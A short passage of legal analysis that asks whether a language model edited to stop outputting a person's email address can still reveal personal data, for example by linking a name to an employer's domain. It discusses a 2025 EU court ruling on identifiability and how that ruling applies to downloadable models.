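The full-sequence argument is also weaker in law than in security. The legal test concerns personal data, and information about a person doesn't have to be complete or secret to qualify. If an edited model no longer outputs David's email address but still links his name to his employer's domain, it probably reveals personal data, even though nobody could email him using that information alone.

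Whether a fragment counts as personal data has come to depend more on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded records can be personal data for an organization that can identify the people in them, but not necessarily for others. Two months later, the European Commission proposed adding a similar principle to the data protection regulation. This could help a company that keeps an edited model on its own servers and cannot tell who a fragment belongs to. It would help less with a model that anyone can download, because some of the people who download it will have the staff list.
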